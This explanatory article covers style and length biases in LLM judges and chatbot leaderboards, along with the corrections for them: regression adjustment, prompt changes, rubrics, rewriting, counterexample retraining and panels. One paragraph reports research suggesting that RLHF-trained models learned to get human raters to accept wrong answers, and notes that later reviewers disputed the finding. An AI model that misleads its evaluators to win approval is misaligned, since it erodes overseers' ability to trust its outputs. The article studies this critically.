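Five models that shared sixth place before the adjustment for style ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. The top two models kept their places, so the adjustment changed ranks most in the middle of the table, where many models had similar ratings. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first.

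The ranks also depend on which features the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus rose to eighth when LMSYS adjusted only for markdown, but only to tenth when it also adjusted for length.

Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same four features for its own ratings. The leaderboard's site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It also reports each model's rank spread, the best and worst ranks consistent with the margins of error, which helps readers see when a jump of several places means little.

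The method has also changed as Arena has found new problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 Arena switched the search leaderboard back to unadjusted ratings by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each effect.

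### Length control for LLM judges

AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports how often the model wins. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues proposed a length-controlled version. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French chatbot arena, describes the Arena's style control as an adaptation of that version.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval also adds a length term to a logistic regression. It then predicts how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. As LMSYS describes it, the length term is

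$$\tanh\left(\frac{a - b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function levels off near 1, so the adjustment hardly grows once an answer is more than two standard deviations longer. Unlike the Arena's feature, this one treats 20 tokens against 40 in the same way as 500 against 520.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the fitted weight for length is 0.5. A 60% win rate corresponds to $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ on the regression's scale. Length accounts for $0.5 \times \tanh(1) = 0.38$ of that. Adjusting for length therefore leaves 0.03, or a win rate of about 51%, which removes almost the whole lead.

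### Does the adjustment remove real quality?

That model's 60% may reflect better answers. If its answers were longer because they explained more, the judge could have preferred the explanations, and the regression would still attribute the wins to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem. For example, a worked solution to a reasoning question makes an answer both longer and better.

The weight for one feature can include part of the effect of another feature that the regression leaves out. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the published weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The weight for length can likewise include the effect of completeness, and no one has a count of useful facts to put into the regression.

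Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment suggests that voters often reward qualities that come with length, not length itself. People in the experiment chose the longer version in only about a third of pairs, whereas longer answers had the advantage in the Arena's votes. The comparison is rough because the people and the answers were different. If voters do reward these other qualities, style control lowers thorough models' scores too much.

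The regression can also remove too little of the effect of style, because it adjusts only for features that have been measured. When Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the regression, the ranking changed again, with Grok-3 falling and Claude 3.7 rising. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of about 100 Elo points, although positive answers may also have been better in other ways. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones (54%), perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

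An adjusted rating therefore does not measure quality alone. Comparing it with the unadjusted rating shows how much a model's position depends on its style, or on traits that correlate with that style. A model that ranks high on both is probably good. When the two disagree, only an experiment that changes style alone could show which better reflects the model's quality. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials.

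### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can tune a model to suit voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the publicised Arena result came from a different version, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its policy.

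Voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, but the ranking misled readers because they thought it described the model they could download. In an example ranking that accompanies LMArena's *Arena-Rank* and doesn't adjust for style, the experimental version scored 1,067 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,061, a difference within the margins of error. The experimental model fell when Arena controlled for formatting, emoji and tone, so part of its appeal seems to have been its cheerful style, though the analysis can't rule out that its cheerful answers were also better.

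The main problem was that the two versions were different models, which statistical adjustment wouldn't have solved. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires a developer who wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until retesting is complete. Developers may still test several unreleased variants privately, so they can learn which style wins votes.

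### Do benchmarks with LLM judges agree with tests that have known answers?

Most LLM-judged benchmarks give the judge a rubric, and a natural first check is whether its verdicts follow it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this for Arena-Hard-Auto. Their judges gave an overall verdict after judging the same five criteria as in *Style Outweighs Substance*, the earlier paper that tested sarcastic and false answers. The researchers used a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five others. If a judge simply weighed up its five verdicts, the regression should explain nearly all the variation. These are the shares it left unexplained:

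| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The unexplained part may include bias, but it also includes random variation and cases where the program couldn't find a verdict in the judge's text and recorded "no preference". Some of DeepSeek's 90% may come from bad formatting. But a judge isn't usefully applying the rubric if its overall verdict has so little to do with its own verdicts on the criteria.

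This doesn't show in the final ratings. After the benchmark converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall rating. Feuer and colleagues see this as an illusion of stability, which is partly fair. A ranking averages over hundreds of questions, so it can be more reliable than the verdicts behind it. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for one style, and the ranking that preference produces looks just as stable.

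An LLM judge can also follow its rubric and still be wrong. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues compared LLM judges' preferences with benchmarks that measure safety, world knowledge and instruction following more directly, and report that the two did not correlate. A model could therefore climb an LLM-judged leaderboard without knowing more or following instructions better.

This is a real warning, but the missing correlation also has less worrying explanations. Friendly, well-organised answers have some value even if they don't raise a score on a knowledge test. Correlations also shrink when the models being compared are similar, as models fine-tuned from the same base often are. And the judges in both papers are old. The best of the recent judges that Norman and colleagues tested closely track correct answers on questions that have one. It would take a new comparison to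 find out whether their rankings on open-ended questions match rankings on tests with known answers.

### What training does with a judge's preferences

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced in July that the site would rank models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. These reward models can learn any preference for style in the users' votes, and developers use reward models for training as well as for ranking.

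Training can enlarge a small preference. RLHF usually rewards high scores while penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best possible result of this trade-off is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is its probability after training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Adding the same bonus to every answer's reward doesn't change these probabilities, just as it doesn't change a ranking. If only answers with bullets get a bonus $b$, and the answers are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of using bullets by $e^{b/\beta}$.

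Suppose a chatbot uses bullets in 20% of its answers, the bonus is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 5, so the chatbot now uses bullets 83% of the time. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.3$, it uses them 40% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, but the calculation shows why a bias that barely affects a ranking can still change how a chatbot writes.

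Length has a similar effect in practice. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, gave substantially longer answers after reinforcement learning that rewarded only quality than after training that also controlled length. On the hard prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard, the paper's own length-control method scored 20.4 with standard ratings and 17.3 with length-adjusted ones. The length-adjusted scores were 16.6 for quality-only training and 16.9 and 14.1 for two rival methods. Three of the four methods were less than a point apart after the adjustment, which lowered the score of the paper's method by about three points. A developer's choice of rating could easily matter more than the choice between those three methods.

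The evidence on confidence is weaker. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B was rated more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of quality. Meta trained Llama 2 with a form of RLHF in which the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores, whereas Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The researchers suggest that RLHF raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

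The two models also differed in size, data and developer, and any of these could explain the gap. The comparison used only five average scores per model, one for each style instruction and one for the baseline. Llama was also better at following style instructions, which could by itself have made its assertive answers sound more assertive. In the published example, its answer without an instruction was not assertive and warned that making sloe gin at home might be illegal. Hosking and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend repeating the test with the same base model. Command's results at least show that good ratings don't require such an assertive tone.

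More worryingly, RLHF may make wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long passages. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. They accepted wrong answers more often when the models had been trained with RLHF, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems, although the training had not made the models better at the tasks. If the result holds, human approval can rise during training while accuracy does not improve.

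Wen and colleagues' finding may not hold. Researchers who later reviewed the code reported serious bugs that they said made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The effect is still plausible, because a model trained on hurried raters' judgments is rewarded as much for an error they miss as for a correct answer. But Wen and colleagues' percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens when developers train chatbots with a reward model that works properly.

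## Which corrections reduce the effect of style, and at what cost?

If style sways a judge, an evaluator can change the prompt, edit the answers before they are judged, or retrain or replace the judge. Regression adjustments, such as the Arena's style control, are applied to the votes afterward. Any of these corrections could also make the judge less responsive to content. A correction can also raise the judge's agreement with people without weakening its preference for bullet points.

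### Changing the prompt

Soumik tried several prompts on the five judges from the markdown experiment. The simplest asked only for a verdict and a reason. Other versions added one of these:

- a rubric of five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning), each scored from 1 to 5
- a step-by-step analysis before the verdict
- a second call with the answers in the opposite order, which counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed

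The table compares the simple prompt with a version that combines all three. Agreement is measured against human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, including ties. A positive length score means that the judge prefers the longer answer.

| Judge | Agreement, simple | Agreement, combined | Length score, simple | Length score, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
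| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

Agreement rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain significant after correcting for tests of 20 combinations of judge and method. Llama's gain of 4.5 points is not significant after this correction. Agreement hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a study of this size could miss a real gain of two or three points. The rubric alone changed agreement by only −1.0 to +2.2 points.

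Some of Flash's gain may come from declaring more ties. People called 24% of the comparisons a tie, so a judge that never declared one could agree with them at most 76% of the time. Flash declared a tie in 4% of comparisons with the simple prompt and 16% with the combined one. Claude's ties fell from 24% to 12%, so its gain must have another source. With the simple prompt, it declared about as many ties as people did, but often on different pairs.

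The combined prompt improved agreement the most but barely changed the preference for markdown. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude's score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.76 to 0.74 and Llama's from 0.40 to 0.35. Step-by-step analysis by itself reduced the preference more, lowering Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60.

The preference for length grew in four of the five judges. With only 50 pairs, most of these changes could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's is large. Soumik suggests that a judge working through a more elaborate prompt may find the longer answer more thorough. A stronger preference for length could raise a judge's agreement with people, because people's votes on MT-Bench are partly predictable from surface features. Higher agreement is therefore poor evidence that a correction has removed a bias.

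Judging each pair in both orders seemed to reduce accuracy on LLMBar, a test set in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and the other four judges also lost accuracy. Much of this loss probably comes from the scoring. A verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie, which is always wrong because LLMBar has no ties. One of the two verdicts is right, though, so a single call would get about half of these pairs right by luck. The 11-point loss therefore suggests that GPT-4o changed its verdict on roughly 22% of the pairs. Giving half a point for each of these pairs would leave average accuracy about where it was and still cancel any preference for one position.

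On LLMBar, the rubric alone lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%, and the combined prompt lowered it to 53.5%. Step-by-step analysis didn't lower any judge's accuracy and raised Claude's from 74% to 87%, so it is the safest of these prompts to try first.

These corrections are cheap. The combined prompt needs two calls per comparison, which together cost about 0.1 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.

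Warning a judge about style seems to help less. Ji and colleagues told judges to consider the influence of style before scoring research ideas. Averaged over four judges, style bias rose slightly (by 0.015), while recognition of substance improved by about five percentage points and preference for substance over packaging by about two. Other judges also deducted points for bad grammar despite being told not to.

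### Giving each criterion its own score

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 compare answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, because a single verdict may not show which quality decided it. They then calculated Elo ratings for each quality. In its overall verdicts, GPT-4 had ranked long answers with major factual errors above long ungrammatical ones. On accuracy alone, the answers with errors were rated 794 and the ungrammatical ones 1018, so an ungrammatical answer would be expected to win 78% of the time. On helpfulness, the ratings were almost equal, at 926 for the answers with errors and 908 for the ungrammatical ones.

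Bad grammar still affected the accuracy ratings. The ungrammatical answer contained no factual errors, yet GPT-4 rated its accuracy 182 points below that of the correct, well-written answer. The bad grammar may have made some claims hard to interpret, or the quality of the writing may have influenced the accuracy rating even where the claims were clear.

Asking about accuracy separately did not help the crowd workers, because a more precise question is little use to raters who don't check the facts. The workers rated the short correct answer 963 for accuracy and the short answer with major errors 955, which implies they would prefer the correct one only slightly more than half the time.

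Asking three questions also triples the number of calls, and someone still has to decide how much each criterion should count. Putting all the criteria in one call would be cheaper but would bring back the halo effect, which separate calls roughly halved in Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking. That test was exploratory, one of the six judges showed no improvement, and less correlated marks aren't necessarily more accurate.

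Detailed rubrics can also miss differences that people notice when they compare two answers directly. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a summary judgment brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks against a rubric written by legal experts, and compared the answers to other tasks in pairs.

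In the direct comparisons, lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put that answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The rubric did worse partly because answers of different quality received the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. A different rubric might have separated them better.

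Length may explain much of the lawyers' success in the comparisons, because the answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the weaker answer with a new one longer than the excellent answer. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs and chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original pairs.

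A simple model splits the original result into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remaining part, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two win rates gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves $Q$ = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing, though the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 44% to 94%. The estimate also depends on reversing the lengths having changed nothing else. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, so some of the 66% could reflect real quality.

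By this model, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if the lengths were equal. That is not much better than the rubric's 54.2%, although the rubric scores may have benefited from length too, and the 300 pairs were not a random sample. The experiment shows that comparisons save time, but it gives much weaker evidence that they detect quality better once length is taken into account.

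LLM judges showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4 chose the answer of higher intended quality in 59.9% of comparisons, but its rubric scores ranked that answer higher only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The better answers earned more points for meeting criteria but lost them through deductions for faults. Removing the deductions improved GPT-5.4's ordering considerably. An evaluator whose rubric includes deductions should therefore also check the scores without them.

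### Labelling or rewriting the style

Ji and colleagues trained an extractor, a version of the small model Qwen3.5-4B, to identify style for the judge rather than relying on the judge to notice it. For each research idea, the extractor writes a note describing the idea's style, how far that style departs from neutral writing, and what the judge should not reward. If an idea is wordy, the note might include an instruction not to reward elaboration. The judge receives the note along with the original text and still decides the score.

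To train the extractor, the researchers ran the judge once with an ideal note and once with the extractor's note. They adjusted the extractor until the two sets of scores were as similar as possible. The judge stayed unchanged, so the method also works with judges that evaluators can't retrain.

Averaged over four judges, style bias fell from 0.566 to 0.501. Recognition of substance rose from 50.4% to 75.9%, and preference for substance over packaging from 55.4% to 89.9%. Averaging each judge's results over the three background settings gives a more mixed picture:

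| Judge | Style bias | Recognises substance | Prefers substance to packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |

All four judges got better at telling strong ideas from weak ones, although style bias fell in the two smallest and rose in the other two. For Qwen3.5-27B, this is probably a good trade-off, since that judge had often failed to distinguish the versions at all. But the trade-off wouldn't suit an evaluator who needs scores that don't change with style.

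Part of the improvement against packaging may also come from penalizing hype. In that test, the persuasive version is always the weak one, so a judge could do well by marking down anything that sounds grand. A variant of the method shows how this can happen. When a general-purpose LLM wrote the notes for Qwen3.5-4B, the judge preferred substance to packaging every time, but its style bias doubled to 1.28 and its recognition of substance fell to 50%. The trained extractor avoided that extreme. Testing it on strong ideas with persuasive packaging, in styles absent from its training, would show how much of its benefit carries over.

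Another option is to rewrite every answer in the same style before judging, which can help only if style caused the error. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealMath-Eval* on high-school students' maths exam answers, which experts had marked with a detailed scheme. Software had already turned the handwriting into English text. The best of four LLM judges matched the experts' mark exactly on 38% of the 224 answers, while a second human marker matched it on 82% of a sample of 50.

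The researchers took 72 answers that the judge had marked at least two points above or below the experts' marks and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning. The judge's marks were still at least two points off for 64 of them (88.9%). The improvement in the other eight may not be due to the rewriting. Because the researchers had chosen answers with large marking errors, some marks would probably have moved closer to the experts' if the judge had marked the same text again.

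In 41% of the cases where Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off, the main problem was how severely to penalise a mistake. For example, Gemini often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation error, while the human markers applied the scheme strictly. Tidier writing can't resolve these disagreements because they concern the marking rules.

Changing the prompt didn't help. Adding a step to verify the marking raised the share of Gemini's marks that were at least two points off from 28.7% to 34.8%. When the judges were shown two marked examples of the same problem, the two best judges still had under 40% exact matches.

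Rewriting may also change the answer's content. If the rewriter adds a missing step or makes a cautious claim more confident, the judge no longer scores what the student or chatbot wrote. An evaluator can limit this risk by using a fixed rule that removes only markdown symbols. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before judging, but did not test how well this works.

### Retraining a reward model on counterexamples

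A reward model's preferences come from its training pairs, so its developer can add pairs that contradict an unwanted preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this counterfactual data augmentation. It works roughly like this for jargon:

1. Take an answer to a question in an existing set of preference labels.
2. Have an LLM rewrite it with more jargon, leaving the rest as it was.
3. Add the two versions to the training data as a new pair, with the jargon version marked as worse.
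4. Continue training the reward model on the enlarged set.

In the exercise example, the new pair would teach the model to prefer "maintain healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". The two answers otherwise say nearly the same thing, so the model can predict the label only by learning something about the jargon.

Suppose 1,000 training pairs each contain one structured and one unstructured answer, and the structured one wins in 655 of them, about the rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in their reward models' training data. Adding 310 pairs in which the structured answer loses brings its share of wins to exactly half (655 of 1,310), so structure alone no longer predicts the winner. Adding 1,000 such pairs instead would reduce the share to 33%, and the model might learn to score structured answers lower.

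Retraining reduced the reward models' average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between their skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Their overall performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same, so retraining seems to have harmed their other abilities little.

The skew gap halved, but miscalibration fell by only about a sixth. This makes sense because counterexamples reduce a model's overall preference for jargon without teaching it when a reader would welcome jargon.

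The labels need to match people's preferences. People usually preferred the version without jargon, so labeling the version with jargon as worse is usually right. Labeling structured answers as worse would reduce the skew, but people liked structure, so it would train the model to score against their preferences. The safest approach is to collect human choices on a sample of the new pairs before deciding on the labels.

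### Does a better judge or a panel help?

A newer or more expensive judge is often better at recognising factual errors, but it isn't always better at marking students' work. Mao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's marks were at least two points off for 41.1% of students' answers, compared with 26.3% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In Sunkavalli's audit, the correlation between LLM and human essay marks was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

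Upgrading the judge model can also change how harshly it marks. On essays marked out of 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, although its scores correlated slightly better with the human marks. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its average marks would fall sharply even if the students wrote just as well.

An evaluator can correct such shifts with anchors, a set of answers that people have already scored. The simplest method subtracts the judge's average error on the anchors from all its scores. With 100 anchor essays, this reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points, and ten anchors were enough for most of that reduction. The method also removed almost all of the false decline between the two Claude versions.

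Anchors help less with pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human marks. Subtracting the judge's average error cut this to 10% but raised the share of wrongly passed essays from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. This correction changes every score by the same amount, so it can't change the order of the essays or remove a preference for one style.

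Averaging several scores from the same judge makes the result more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the 12 essay judges met the consistency standard Sunkavalli had set in advance with one call, and the other three needed two.

Combining different judges can reduce errors that they don't share. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ judges has an error variance of

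$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of five judges reduces the error variance to 20% of a single judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can bring it below 50%. LLM judges make many of the same errors, so a panel of five may be worth much less than it costs.

A panel can reduce a style bias when some of its judges have the opposite preference. In Soumik's experiment, the five judges' average length score was +0.18, because Claude's and GPT-4o's slight preferences for shorter answers partly offset the other three judges' preference for longer ones. All five preferred markdown, so their average score of +0.53 included no opposing preference.

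Majority voting can strengthen a preference that the judges share. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 would each choose markdown about 84% to 88% of the time if they never declared ties. If their choices were otherwise independent, the majority would choose it about 95% of the time. Voting also made large errors more common in marking the mathematics answers, where the share of marks at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 31.2%.

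### Setting a limit on the remaining bias

If no correction removes a bias, an evaluator can still work out which conclusions it could overturn. Suppose a judge adds an average of between 0 and $b$ points to each chatbot's scores because of its style. The observed gap between chatbots A and B is then the true gap plus the difference between their bonuses, so

$$|\text{observed gap} - \text{true gap}| \le b$$

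If $b$ is 0.4 and the chatbots score 7.8 and 7.1, at least 0.3 points of the gap are real. If they score 7.3 and 7.1, the bonus could account for the whole gap, and the evaluator should report that the test can't separate them. The drawback of this approach is that some comparisons stay undecided.

The limit is much tighter when every answer with a certain feature gets the same bonus, because then the only thing that matters is the difference in how often the two chatbots use that feature. Limits for several features have to be added together.

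This guarantee covers only the features tested when measuring $b$, and it fails if their effect is larger on new answers than it was in the test. The evaluator also has to allow for sampling error in both $b$ and the scores.

### How to test a judge before using it

These experiments suggest the following procedure for an evaluator who wants to use an LLM judge to compare chatbots:

1. **Define the score.** Write down what it should measure and whether presentation counts.
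2. **Collect human verdicts.** Take about 100 questions of the kind the evaluation will use, with answers from the chatbots it will compare. Have at least two people judge the answers independently, with enough time to check facts. How often they agree with each other indicates how much agreement to expect from the judge.
3. **Make altered copies.** For content, change a number, reverse a claim or remove a necessary caveat. For style, add padding, markdown or a more confident tone, and attach an unsupported note that someone has carefully revised the answer. Make small edits by hand. If an LLM writes the larger ones, use two rewrites, as in RATE, and read a sample to check that nothing else changed.
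4. **Run the judge as it will run in practice.** Use the same model version and prompt. Show pairs in both orders, and have the judge score some unaltered answers twice to see how much its scores vary without any edit.
5. **Compare the effects of style and content.** Suppose a false fact costs 1.6 points and padding adds 0.4, so padding can make up for a quarter of a false fact. If a new prompt reduces these effects to 0.8 and 0.3, the padding effect is smaller but now makes up for more than a third. The old prompt was better.
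6. **Try corrections one at a time.** Start with step-by-step analysis, then separate calls for each criterion. Choose a correction on half of the questions and confirm it on the other half, because the best of several prompts will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.
7. **Check the sample size.** A test with 100 pairs is enough to notice a judge that chooses markdown 90% of the time when people choose it 60% of the time, but a gap of five points would need many more pairs.
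8. **Keep a fixed set of answers for later.** Have the judge score them again whenever the model or prompt changes. In Sunkavalli's audit, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts between model versions, while the smallest, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100.
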